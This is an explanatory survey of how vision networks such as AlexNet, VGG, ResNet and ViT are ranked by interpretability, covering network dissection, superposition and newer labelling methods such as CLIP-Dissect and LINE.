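# Ranking vision models by interpretability: network dissection and human experiments

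## Units, concepts and the scoring of whole models

A vision model is a neural network that turns an image into numbers a computer can use to name, find or compare what is in it. The network has many layers of small components, and for about a decade researchers have tried to work out what these components respond to and whether some models are easier to understand than others. Their rankings disagree. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) counted how many visual concepts from a labelled image collection had a matching component in each network. The deeper networks scored higher, with ResNet first, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran experiments with people instead. They found that none of the newer models they tested was easier to understand than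 GoogLeNet, which was then almost ten years old, and the latest designs looked slightly worse. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) ran a different human test on more recent models and found that four widely used ones were generally harder to understand than plain image classifiers of the same size.

### What a unit is

The older networks in these rankings are convolutional neural networks (CNNs). Each convolutional layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of weights that slide across the image or, in later layers, across the previous layer's output. At each position, the filter computes one number, which is high when the patch beneath it matches the filter's pattern. These numbers form a grid called the activation map. It has the same layout as the image, so a high value in its upper left corner means the filter found its pattern in the upper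 left of the image.

Researchers call the filter's output a channel and usually treat the whole channel as one unit. This makes sense because every number in a channel comes from the same filter applied in a different place. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) write a unit's activation as a function of the image and the position in it. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 such units, and VGG-16's has 512.

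Activation maps get coarser with depth. In GoogLeNet, an earlier block has maps of 28 by 28 values and a later one has maps of 14 by 14, so a unit in the later block covers the whole photograph with 196 values. Laying the map over the photograph requires enlarging the map first.

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches, typically 16 pixels on a side, which gives 196 patches for a 224 by 224 pixel image. Each patch becomes a list of numbers, 768 of them in the common ViT-B/16 model. Instead of sliding filters, the network's main layers use blocks with two steps. An attention step mixes information between patches, then a feedforward step takes each patch's list separately, expands it to 3,072 numbers and shrinks it back to 768.

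*What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) treats one position in each patch's list of numbers, say the 40th, as a unit. Arranging the 196 values at that position in the patches' original layout gives an activation map much like a CNN's. In one example, the unit seems to respond to gravel. The image that activates it most shows a lizard on a pebbly road, and the map is bright over the pebbles and dark over the lizard.

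A transformer's design doesn't guarantee such a tidy map, since attention lets every patch influence every other from the first block on. Ghiasi and colleagues found that the maps stay local anyway until the last layer, where a unit for shopping carts responded almost evenly across the whole image. They also had to choose which of the network's numbers to treat as units. The 3,072 numbers inside the feedforward step gave them legible pictures of what a unit responds to, while other parts of the network gave mostly noise. Zimmermann and colleagues likewise took their transformer units only from the feedforward layers, and *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) defines a neuron in nearly the same way. Comparisons between CNNs and transformers depend on this convention, which is reasonable but not the only one possible.

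*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit more broadly, as any single number that a network computes from its input. This includes weighted combinations of neurons and the features of a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active features in a large learned set. Colin and colleagues tested sparse autoencoder features. The other rankings in the opening paragraph use the network's own units.

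### Why researchers study single units

Part of the reason is historical. In work published in 1962, Hubel and Wiesel recorded from individual cells in the cat's visual cortex and sorted them into simple and complex cells by what each responded to. Zimmermann and colleagues describe the study of single units in networks as similar in spirit to this work. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) prefer the comparison with the microscope and early cell biology. They hope that once researchers know what the units in two neighbouring layers detect, they can read the connections between those layers as a small algorithm. For example, one GoogLeNet unit detects cars by combining evidence of windows at the top of its field with wheels at the bottom.

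There is also direct evidence that single units matter to what a network does. Bau, Zhu and colleagues studied a VGG-16 network trained, without object labels, to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. One of its units still responded to airplanes, well enough that a simple cut-off on its activation separated airplane photographs from others with 85.6% accuracy (guessing would give 50%). When they switched off the four units most important for recognising ski resorts, which detected snow, mountains, houses and trees, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. With the top twenty switched off, it fell to 53.5%, close to guessing, while accuracy over all 365 scenes barely changed.

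None of this proves that a single unit is the right thing to look at. A layer with 256 units is a space with 256 dimensions, in which each unit is one axis, and a concept could lie along a direction that combines dozens of units. In an influential 2013 paper, Szegedy and colleagues reported that individual units looked no more meaningful than random combinations of them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains the usual reply, which is that most layers apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately. This sets the units' axes apart from other directions and gives concepts some reason to line up with them, but doesn't guarantee that they will. Zimmermann and colleagues explicitly assume this alignment in their method. They argue that the assumption cannot be entirely misguided, because people do better than chance in their tests, but they concede that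 other ways of encoding features remain possible.

### Polysemantic units and superposition

Some units break the assumption. Olah and colleagues describe a GoogLeNet unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Synthetic images optimized to activate the unit contain whiskers, furry legs and car fronts as separate things, which suggests that it isn't responding to a feature they share, such as a shiny roundness. A unit that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic.

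The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by spreading the features over shared units. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in very small networks, one of which had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover all five. The network stored only the two most important features when the features were nearly always present, but it stored more than two when each feature was rare.

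Two units can store five features if each feature is assigned an arrow of length 1 in the plane, with the arrows spaced 72 degrees apart. When only feature 1 is present, the units take on the coordinates of arrow 1. Projecting those coordinates onto each feature's arrow gives 1 for feature 1, about 0.31 for each of its two neighbours, and about −0.81 for each of the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from every result and setting negative values to zero leaves only feature 1, at 0.69. In symbols, the network stores the features x as h = Wx and recovers them as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where the columns of W are the arrows, b is the −0.31, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero.

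Superposition is useful only if features rarely occur together, because some combinations give wrong readings. If features 1 and 3 are both present, the readings for both drop to zero, while the reading for feature 2, which lies between them and is absent, is 0.31. Olah and colleagues saw something like this in GoogLeNet. In the layer after the clean car detector described above, the network spreads its car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs, and cars and dogs rarely appear in the same photograph.

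In the five-arrow example, a researcher looking only at the first unit would see it respond to three different features (if arrow 1 points along that unit's axis) and would call it polysemantic. But a unit can also be polysemantic without superposition, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes the two ideas. Two units can represent two features without superposition, yet if the features' arrows lie at 45 degrees to the axes, a unit will still respond to both.

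### Model families and training

The same few names recur in every ranking. In rough order of appearance:

- AlexNet (2012), by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, is a CNN with five convolutional layers.
- VGG (2014) comes from Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, who used very small filters and went to 16–19 layers.
- GoogLeNet (2014), also known as InceptionV1, has 22 layers, and Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, built it from modules that run filters of several sizes side by side.
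- ResNet (2016) adds shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer, which made networks of 152 layers practical to train.
- DenseNet (2017) goes further and passes each layer's output to all later layers in the same block.
- ViT (2020) is the vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied directly to sequences of image patches.
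- CLIP (2021) is a way of training rather than an architecture: an image network, either a ResNet or a ViT, learns to match pictures with their captions. SigLIP (2023) is a close relative.
- ConvNeXt (2022) is a ResNet that Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, modernised step by step along transformer lines, without adding attention.
- DINO is a family of vision transformers that learn from images alone. The versions in the recent human tests are DINOv2 (2023) and DINOv3 (2025).

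A vision model can be newer or deeper than another without being larger. The survey *The History Began from AlexNet* (2018) lists 60 million parameters (adjustable weights) for AlexNet, 138 million for VGG-19 and only 7 million for GoogLeNet, although GoogLeNet is the deepest of the three. ConvNeXt-B, the largest model in the test by Zimmermann and colleagues, has 89 million, fewer than VGG-19. A finding about depth therefore may not apply to size.

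What a network learns also depends on its training. Most networks in the older rankings were trained on labelled photographs. The network predicts a label, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the correct label more likely next time. ImageNet has 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, and its object-centric labels name the main thing in each picture. Places has scene-centric labels, which name settings such as kitchen, living room or coast. Places205 has 2.4 million images of 205 scene types, and Places365 has 1.6 million images of 365. A photograph labelled "kitchen" contains a stove, cupboards and perhaps a person, but these have no labels of their own.

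Self-supervised training takes its correct answers from the images themselves instead of from human labels. A network may have to restore the colours of a photograph converted to grey, reassemble an image from shuffled tiles, or predict the sound that goes with a video frame. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) examined twelve networks trained on tasks like these, nearly all built on AlexNet. The DINO models are also self-supervised, on a far larger scale. CLIP and SigLIP fall between supervised and self-supervised training, because they learn from captions that people wrote. Colin and colleagues group all four as foundation models, meaning models pretrained on broad data for many later uses.

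### From a unit score to a model score

To rank models, researchers score each unit and then combine the unit scores into one number for each model. Both steps involve choices, and researchers tend to justify those in the first step at much greater length than those in the second.

In network dissection, a unit's score measures how much the regions where it is most active overlap with regions that people have labelled with a concept. In the forced-choice experiments, people look at example images for a unit and pick which of two new images activates it more, and the unit's score is the share of correct answers. Oikarinen and colleagues, who fitted 19 earlier methods for evaluating such units into one mathematical scheme, class network dissection as a pixel-by-pixel comparison with labelled data and the experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues as a judgement by crowd workers on whole images.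 A unit can score well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, if it responds to something recognisable that is missing from the labelled data, people may predict its activity easily while network dissection gives it a low score. The forced-choice task also does not require anyone to name what the unit detects.

For the second step, Bau, Zhou and colleagues count the different concepts that at least one unit in the layer matches, which they call unique detectors. Ten units that match dogs add one to the total. Zhou and colleagues also report this count divided by the number of units in the layer, but they prefer the count itself because it better reflects the diversity of concepts a network covers. Zimmermann and colleagues take an average over units, and Colin and colleagues report a median.

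The choice between a count and a share can change which layer ranks higher. Suppose that layer A has 200 units and matches 60 different concepts, while layer B has 1,000 units and matches 90. B ranks higher by the number of concepts, 90 to 60, but A ranks higher by concepts as a share of units, 30% to 9%. If people then took the forced-choice test on a sample of units from each layer, they might well get 80% right for both, because average accuracy doesn't depend on how many units a layer has or whether they duplicate one another. Counting concepts also requires a cut-off for what qualifies as a match, and a unit that barely clears it adds as much to the count as a near-perfect one.

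The rankings also use different units. Bau, Zhou and colleagues compared architectures by scoring every unit in each network's last convolutional layer. Zimmermann and colleagues drew 84 units at random from each model. They chose a layer first and then a unit within it, because CNNs usually have more units in their later layers, which a plain random draw would have favoured. Colin and colleagues used a single late layer and selected the features that contributed most to each model's predictions on a fixed set of 559 images. A ResNet's place in one ranking may therefore depend on units that another ranking doesn't include.

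## How network dissection scores a unit

Bau and colleagues score each unit by how well its most active regions match the outlines people have drawn around things such as dogs, lamps and roads. The unit takes the name of the concept it matches best, provided the match is good enough. The method needs only a labelled image collection and one pass of its images through the network. It involves no extra training and nobody has to look at the units, which made it practical to compare many networks.

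### The labelled images

Bau and colleagues assembled the collection, Broden (short for "broadly and densely labeled dataset"), from five existing ones. Its 1,197 concepts fall into six categories.

| Category | Average images per concept | Concepts | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 491 | 584 | Pascal-Context and ADE |
| Scene | 38 | 468 | ADE |
| Part | 854 | 234 | Pascal-Part and ADE |
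| Texture | 140 | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset |
| Material | 1,703 | 32 | OpenSurfaces |
| Colour | 59,250 | 11 | a program that names each pixel's colour |

The category counts add up to more than 1,197, presumably because some words belong to several categories. Scene and texture labels cover a whole image, while the rest apply to individual pixels. Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, ignored distinctions such as left and right, and dropped any label with fewer than 10 images. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

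About three quarters of the entries are scenes or objects. Textures get 47 words, and there is no category for shapes or spatial arrangements, so the method can recognise some kinds of unit much more easily than others.

### From activation map to label

Bau and colleagues run the Broden images through AlexNet, whose last convolutional layer, conv5, has 256 units. For each unit, they collect every value in its activation maps and find the threshold that only 0.5% of those values exceed. Because each unit has its own threshold, a unit with generally low activations has about as much active area as one with high activations.

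They then enlarge the activation map to the size of the photograph by bilinear interpolation, which fills in each new pixel with a weighted average of the nearest original values. They mark a pixel as active if its value reaches the unit's level, which gives a mask with the same resolution as the human labels.

The score for unit k and concept c is the intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

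Here M(x) is the unit's mask for image x, L(x) is the region labelled with the concept, and |·| is the number of pixels in a region. The sums run over the whole dataset before the division, so a unit that matches the concept perfectly in a few images but misses it everywhere else still scores low. The sums skip images that have no labels from the concept's category. Otherwise, a lamp unit's score would fall when it responded to a lamp in a photograph labelled only for materials.

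As a made-up example, suppose Broden had 200 million pixels. The unit's active regions would cover 0.5% of them, or 1,000,000 pixels. If lamps covered 600,000 pixels, and 120,000 of those were also in the active regions, the union would be 1,480,000 pixels and the IoU would be 120,000 / 1,480,000, or about 0.08.

Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if its IoU exceeds 0.04, so this unit easily qualifies. That threshold is very lenient. The unit would still qualify with an overlap of only 62,000 pixels, in which case about 94% of its most active area would lie outside the lamps and it would miss about 90% of the lamp pixels.

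The cut-off is less arbitrary than it looks, though, because passing it is decent evidence that the unit has something to do with lamps, or with things found near lamps. If the active area fell at random, only about 3,000 of its pixels would land on lamps, so 62,000 is about twenty times what chance would give. The fixed active area also limits how high a score can go. The eleven colours divide up all the pixels, about 9% each on average, so a unit whose active area lay entirely on one colour of that size would score only 0.5 / 9, or about 0.055. An IoU of 0.05 can therefore mean a nearly perfect colour unit or a poor lamp unit. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues report bus and airplane detectors that score above 0.25 in the best networks.

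When a unit passes the cut-off for several concepts, Bau and colleagues label it with only the highest-scoring one. One GoogLeNet unit in their examples responds to both horses and dogs but gets a single label. The number of unique detectors in a layer is the number of different labels its units receive. Bau and colleagues report that changing the IoU cut-off changes how many detectors each network has, but the networks' ranking stays stable.

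### The human check of the labels

To test whether the labels make sense to people, Bau and colleagues hired raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge descriptions of units in an AlexNet trained on Places205. A rater saw 15 images with a unit's most active patches highlighted, along with a word or short phrase, and answered yes or no to whether the phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases came from network dissection and others from people who had described the same units for an earlier study. The raters didn't know which were which.

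Raters accepted 37% of network dissection's labels in conv1, between 54% and 59% in the three middle layers, and 71% in conv5. They accepted 82% of the human-written labels in conv1 and 91% in conv5. These percentages cover only units that people had managed to describe, which were 57 of 96 in conv1 and 194 of 256 in conv5.

Raters accepted dissection's labels least often for texture units. Zhou and colleagues report that raters accepted 75% of its labels for object units in conv5 but only 39% for texture units, even though they accepted 96% of the human labels for texture units. Some disagreements look harmless, such as a conv4 unit that dissection labeled "crosswalk" and a person labeled "horizontal lines".

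The raters judged labels only from AlexNet, so this check doesn't validate a ranking of networks. Ranking networks by their number of detectors requires the labels to be about equally good in every network. The raters' acceptance of labels nearly doubled between AlexNet's first layer and its last, and it could easily differ between AlexNet and a network with a quite different design.

The check also can't detect when a concept is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Suppose a unit responds only to the pets. A rater who sees just the unit's top images will find that both "pet" and "animal" fit all of them, and won't see that the unit doesn't respond to the bear, the monkey or the flamingo. The raters therefore measure only recall, the share of the unit's active images that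 contain the concept. IoU also lowers the score for images that contain the concept but don't activate the unit, so "pet" scores 1 and "animal" scores 0.5.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests and applied them to 18 ways of scoring a label. They took the best label for a unit and either deleted half of its occurrences at random or added random false ones until there were twice as many. A sound score should fall in both tests. IoU fell for about 94% of units in the first and nearly all in the second, making it one of only five measures to pass. Recall never fell in the second test. Network dissection's formula therefore holds up better than the human check that Bau and colleagues used to support it.

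### Rotating a layer

Szegedy and colleagues reported that single units look no more meaningful than random combinations of units. If that were true, there would be little point in labelling units. Bau and colleagues tested it by rotating a layer.

For example, if one unit responds to dogs and another to lamps, their activations can be plotted as the two coordinates of a point. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new "units", one that adds the dog and lamp signals and one that subtracts one from the other. Neither cleanly detects anything, but no information is lost, because turning the axes back recovers the original values exactly.

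Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation Q to all 256 units of conv5 at once. If f(x) is the layer's original output and g is the rest of the network, the rotated layer outputs r = Qf(x), and g(Qᵀr) gives exactly the same answers as before because Qᵀ undoes the rotation. The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original. With partial rotations, the count fell gradually as the rotation increased.

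Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on Places365 and one on ImageNet, and the count dropped in both. They also tested whether a network could learn to use the rotated layer without being given the inverse rotation. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet and retrained the upper ones, with and without a rotation in between. Accuracy on Places365 reached 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it.

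In this layer, concepts therefore line up with single units far more often than with random directions, contrary to the older finding. But the experiment also shows that two networks can give identical answers to every image while one has five times as many unique detectors as the other. The count of unique detectors therefore reflects how a network arranges its information, and is a poor measure of how much information it has.

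Random directions are also a weak comparison, so some well-chosen combination of units might still match a concept better than any single unit does. Judging by the top images can also be misleading. For some concepts, such as heads, Zhou and colleagues found that the top images for a rotated direction looked highly consistent, and only the IoU over the whole dataset showed the poorer match.

Whether rotation reduces the number of interpretable units also depends on the layer. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) repeats the experiment on newer networks and compares layers with and without an activation function, the nonlinear step that acts on each unit separately. Without that step, the number stayed constant after rotation at one such layer in a modified ResNet-50 and rose in a ConvNeXt. These layers also had far fewer interpretable units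 before rotation. This fits the argument by Elhage and colleagues that features tend to line up with units because of the nonlinear step. Comparing two architectures at different kinds of layer could therefore produce a gap in the count by itself.

### What the score leaves out

Bau and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on Broden's vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues note that Broden lacks some concepts, including some that are hard to name, such as "the corner of a room". They add that a unit can be too specific for the labels. A unit that responds only to the legs of wooden stools will overlap little with everything labelled "chair", so it may not count as a detector even though a person would understand it immediately.

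Zhou and colleagues also concede that the method can't find a group of units that jointly represent a concept. *Net2Vec* (2018) builds on earlier work showing that several filters encode a concept better than one does, and proposes ways to measure how a concept is spread across the filters of a layer. These measurements describe the layer more fully, but they no longer give each unit a single name. A smaller problem is that a unit's response may not be centred on the area it covers, which can shift the enlarged map by a few pixels. Zhou and colleagues also note that the count of unique detectors might favour large networks, which is a concern about the rankings rather than the scoring of a unit.

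A unit's label also depends on the activation threshold, normally 0.5%. Zhou and colleagues varied it from 0.25% to 4%. With a tighter threshold they lost some objects, and as they loosened it, more units took on generic labels such as colours and textures. At the standard setting, one of their units responds to paintings and another to horses, but at a loose setting the best label for both is "brown". They defend the tight threshold because it reveals what is specific about a unit. That seems right, but it means that a label describes only the top 0.5% of the unit's activations.

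The other 99.5% of a unit's activations can correspond to quite different concepts. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) splits each unit's activations into several ranges and labels each range separately, using logical combinations such as "cat or dog". Lower ranges tended to match general concepts such as buildings and sky, often the surroundings of the object that produces the highest activations. Only about 15% of units responded to related concepts in every range, so the other 85% or so count as polysemantic when all ranges are considered, compared with 31% in an earlier study that looked only at the highest activations.

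A unit's label can also depend on the photographs used to probe it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) labelled 123 units of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 twice, once with the ADE part of Broden and once with the Pascal part. Sixty units got very different labels. Unit 239, for example, was labelled a pool-table detector with ADE (IoU 0.07) and a horse detector with Pascal (IoU 0.17). A likely reason is that the two collections contain different things. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE images. Polysemantic units, which respond to several concepts, might explain some of the differences, but this is less likely because a unit's score for the other collection's label was usually below 0.04. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probing a network with images like those it was trained on, which is hard to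 do in a ranking that uses one collection for networks trained on different data.

### Labels from an open vocabulary

If a concept is missing from the vocabulary, the obvious remedy is to use a larger vocabulary. In their 2020 study, Bau, Zhu and colleagues replaced the human-drawn outlines with those of a segmentation model, a network that assigns a concept to each pixel. This avoids labelling every new image by hand, but the vocabulary is still limited to the concepts the segmentation model was trained on.

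*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels units without using outlines. It uses CLIP, which can score how well any text fits any image, to score every image in an unlabelled set against every word in a list, such as the 20,000 most common words in English. It then records the unit's average activation on each image. The unit's label is the word that best fits the 100 or so images with the highest activations, after a penalty for words that also fit the top images of most other units.

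One test compared CLIP-Dissect with network dissection on the final layer of a classifier, where the right answer is known because each unit stands for a class. The test used a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, limited to the 267 classes whose names appear in Broden, and gave both methods the same images and list of concepts. CLIP-Dissect found the exact class name for 58% of the units and network dissection for 44%, even though only network dissection had access to Broden's human labels. CLIP-Dissect also labelled five layers of a ResNet-50 in about four minutes, while network dissection needed more than four hours.

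However, CLIP-Dissect ignores where in the image a unit is active. Oikarinen and Weng say that this makes low-level concepts harder to detect, and that the method works well only on images and words that CLIP handles well. Its scores also don't measure overlap, so one can't simply apply the 0.04 cut-off to them to count detectors.

La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, keep the IoU but change the source of the outlines. The user supplies any list of concepts, at any level of detail, and an open-vocabulary segmentation model marks them in the images. For a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, the overlap scores were about as good as with human outlines, and slightly better at the highest activations (0.079 against 0.070). But at the highest activations, which network dissection uses, only 56% of the labels matched between the two sources.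 Many of the differences are small, such as "CD player" against "video player", but a method that counts distinct labels still counts them as different. In other cases, neither version had a suitable word. For example, one unit seemed to respond to shop windows, and adding the missing words to the vocabulary raised its IoU.

Their other experiment gives reason not to take a high IoU at face value. They used ADE images and their human labels to probe a network trained only to tell bird species apart. One of the best matches at the highest activations was "pool table", with an IoU of 0.33, eight times the usual cut-off, although the network had never needed to recognise a pool table. A group of 100 participants rated how relevant labels were to the network's task on a scale from 1 to 5. Labels from the ADE probe averaged 1.5, while labels from bird photographs and a bird vocabulary averaged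 4.3.

The most recent methods don't use a fixed list of concepts. In *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes a label for a unit, an image generator produces pictures of it, and the pictures are fed to the network to measure how strongly the unit responds. The language model then uses the scores to propose another label, and the process runs for ten rounds. One unit was first labeled "pool table" but responded more strongly to weightlifting. On average, about 25% of the concepts found this way were missing from predefined vocabularies.

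Zaigrajew and colleagues also tested how reliably generated pictures of a label activate the unit more than other images do, with a score of 1 being perfect and 0.5 being chance. On DINOv3, labels from their method, LINE, scored 0.94 and those from CLIP-Dissect scored 0.76. The gap is large, but LINE picks its labels by a very similar criterion, and Oikarinen and colleagues had already shown that tests with generated images favour labels that are too narrow. For example, pictures of black cats will strongly activate a unit that responds to all cats, so the label "black cat" would score well. LINE's result is supported by the fact that it also had the best overall correlation between its labels and the units' activity on images.

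### Testing labels beyond the top images

Correlation is the stricter test because it measures how well a label predicts a unit's activity across all images, including the many that barely activate it. It also did better than IoU when Oikarinen and colleagues compared measures on units whose function they knew. They suspect that dividing activations into "active" and "not active" discards useful information, and that no single threshold suits every unit.

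Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, applied this test to late layers of a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16, both trained on ImageNet. They first used SigLIP to determine which images contain each concept. Labels from network dissection had an average correlation with the units' activity of 0.12 in the ResNet and 0.03 in the transformer. CLIP-Dissect reached about 0.19 in both, and the best method with one concept per unit reached 0.24 in the ResNet and 0.30 in the transformer. They attribute network dissection's poor result to the Broden dataset, which lacks the animal species that these units tend to respond to.

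The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair to network dissection. The Broden dataset may be better suited to lower layers and to networks trained on Places. For the transformer, they also had only one number per unit instead of a map, so they copied that number to every position in the image, which is not how the method was meant to be used.

They then paid people to judge the images for the five most promising methods, which no longer included network dissection. Even the best labels had an average correlation of only about 0.2. The raters were wrong about 13% of the time, which lowers this figure. Taken literally, it means that a label accounts for around 4% of the variation in a unit's activity. A one-concept label can correctly describe the images that activate a unit most and still leave out most of what the unit does.

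Two studies test individual labels on images that weren't used to choose them. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, describe a ResNet-18 unit whose top images suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The activation rate was 0.98 for the coat and only 0.26 for the beards, so the beard label was probably wrong, though it had seemed equally plausible. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) tests labels for 64 units on new pictures from Google Images and confirms a label if at least 80% of the matching pictures activate the unit. Half of the units passed, but a unit that passed could still respond to other things. The unit confirmed as "snowy mountain" was active for 95% of the snowy mountains and 53% of the other pictures.

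## Which models have the most concept detectors

Bau and colleagues counted the unique detectors in the last convolutional layer of four kinds of network. ResNet-152 had the most, followed by VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues later added DenseNet-161, which came second. Both papers plot the counts as bars without printing the numbers, so the size of the gaps between networks isn't clear.

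The comparison used the last convolutional layers because most object and scene detectors appear there. In the AlexNet trained on Places205, people could describe 57 units in conv1, of which 36 responded to colours and 2 to objects. They could describe 194 units in conv5, of which 12 responded to colours and 114 to objects.

The ranking only loosely fits the suggestion in both papers that deeper architectures are more interpretable. AlexNet, the shallowest network, comes last, and the two deepest, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161, come first. However, GoogLeNet has 22 layers and ranks below VGG-16, and DenseNet-161 ranks below the slightly shallower ResNet-152. The five networks also differ in many ways besides depth, so comparing versions of one architecture would be a cleaner test. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) does this for VGG-13 and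 VGG-16, using CLIP to match units with words. In the last layer, VGG-16 had a larger share of units for high-level concepts such as whole objects and animals. This supports a link between depth and the kind of concept a unit detects, though not necessarily the number of concepts.

### Total concepts or concepts per unit

The last convolutional layer has 256 units in AlexNet, 512 in VGG-16 and 2,048 in ResNet-152, so ResNet has eight times as many chances to match a concept as AlexNet. When Zhou and colleagues divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units, VGG had the highest ratio.

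The papers don't print the gaps between models, but they can be bounded using the shares. ResNet has four times as many units as VGG but a lower share, so it must have fewer than four times as many unique detectors. VGG has twice as many units as AlexNet and a higher share, so it must have more than twice as many unique detectors. VGG therefore beats AlexNet on both measures, while the order of ResNet and VGG depends on the measure.

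Zhou and colleagues still rank networks by the plain count because it reflects the diversity of concepts, though it may be biased towards large networks. This choice makes more sense for measuring how many nameable things a network picks out than for judging whether a person will understand a randomly chosen unit.

Dividing the number of concepts by the number of units doesn't remove the effect of width, because wide layers have more units that match the same concept. Suppose that two layers have equally good units, each matching one of 300 concepts at random. A layer with 256 units would cover about 172 concepts, or 67 for every 100 units. A layer with 2,048 units would cover practically all 300, but only 15 for every 100 units.

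Duplicate labels are common. In a ResNet-50 whose last layer also has 2,048 units, SemanticLens labelled 146 units "dog", 34 "insect", 32 "food" and 31 "bird". Those 243 units would add only four to a count of unique concepts.

One solution would be to sample the same number of units from every network, say 256, and count the concepts they detect. Neither dissection paper reports this comparison. Having many detectors for an object also doesn't mean that they are good. In ResNet-152, the correlation between the number of detectors for an object class and their average IoU was only 0.08.

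### Widening AlexNet

Bau and colleagues tested width directly in what they call a preliminary experiment. They widened AlexNet's conv5 from 256 units to 768 and trained the network on Places365. The wider layer had many more detectors and many more unique concepts, although accuracy was half a percentage point lower than the standard AlexNet's. Zhou and colleagues also tripled the width of the earlier layers, except for conv1, and found more unique detectors there too. Accuracy again changed by only about half a point.

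The researchers kept the training data the same, but besides increasing the width, they replaced AlexNet's fully connected layers, which normally follow conv5, with a simple average over each unit's activation map. Most of the gain probably came from width, since a layer with more units can cover more concepts, but it's hard to be sure without a 256-unit version of the new design for comparison.

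Widening conv5 further, to 1,024 and then 2,048 units, added few unique concepts. Bau and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate any more concepts, or that only a limited number of concepts may help it recognise scenes. If the pool of concepts is fixed, duplicates alone would produce this pattern. In the example with 300 concepts, going from 256 to 768 units raises the expected number of unique concepts from 172 to 277, and going on to 2,048 units can add at most 23 more.

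AlexNet did little better with 2,048 units than with 768, which makes it less likely that ResNet ranks first because of width alone. But the papers don't compare the 2,048-unit AlexNet with ResNet, which would be the obvious test.

### Training data and labels

Networks trained on Places had more unique detectors than networks of the same architecture trained on ImageNet. Bau and colleagues suggest that this is because a scene consists of several objects, so detecting them helps a network recognise the scene.

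The architecture was the same in each of these comparisons, but the datasets differ in size and number of classes as well as subject. Broden lacks many of the animal species that ImageNet networks learn to tell apart, so it may also favour Places.

Fine-tuning, or training an already trained network further on new data, gives better evidence that the data matter. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on Places365, the number of unique object detectors fell at first and then kept rising. When they fine-tuned a Places365-trained network on ImageNet, the number slowly dropped. The architecture and the labelled images used for scoring stayed the same, so the new training task must have caused the change, though Broden's bias towards scenes could still exaggerate it.

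About half of the 256 units kept their concept during fine-tuning, 139 from ImageNet to Places365 and 135 in the other direction. The others often switched to a visually similar concept. Of the 117 units that changed from ImageNet to Places365, 47 switched to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture and 18 to one with similar colours. One unit that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls, and two other dog units came to detect horses and cows.

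Supervised training also produced more detectors than self-supervised training. Bau and colleagues compared the conv5 layers of AlexNets, or similar networks, trained on different tasks. The network trained on Places365 had the most unique detectors. The self-supervised networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. The network that learned to colour grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input had no colour. A network trained to match video frames with sounds developed some object detectors, perhaps because people and cars make noise. The training images differed as well as the tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of supervision.

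Captions seem to work more like labels as a training signal. Zhou and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch to caption photographs, using five human-written captions per image, and found many object detectors in its last convolutional layer. Because this network is a ResNet, it can't be ranked with the AlexNets.

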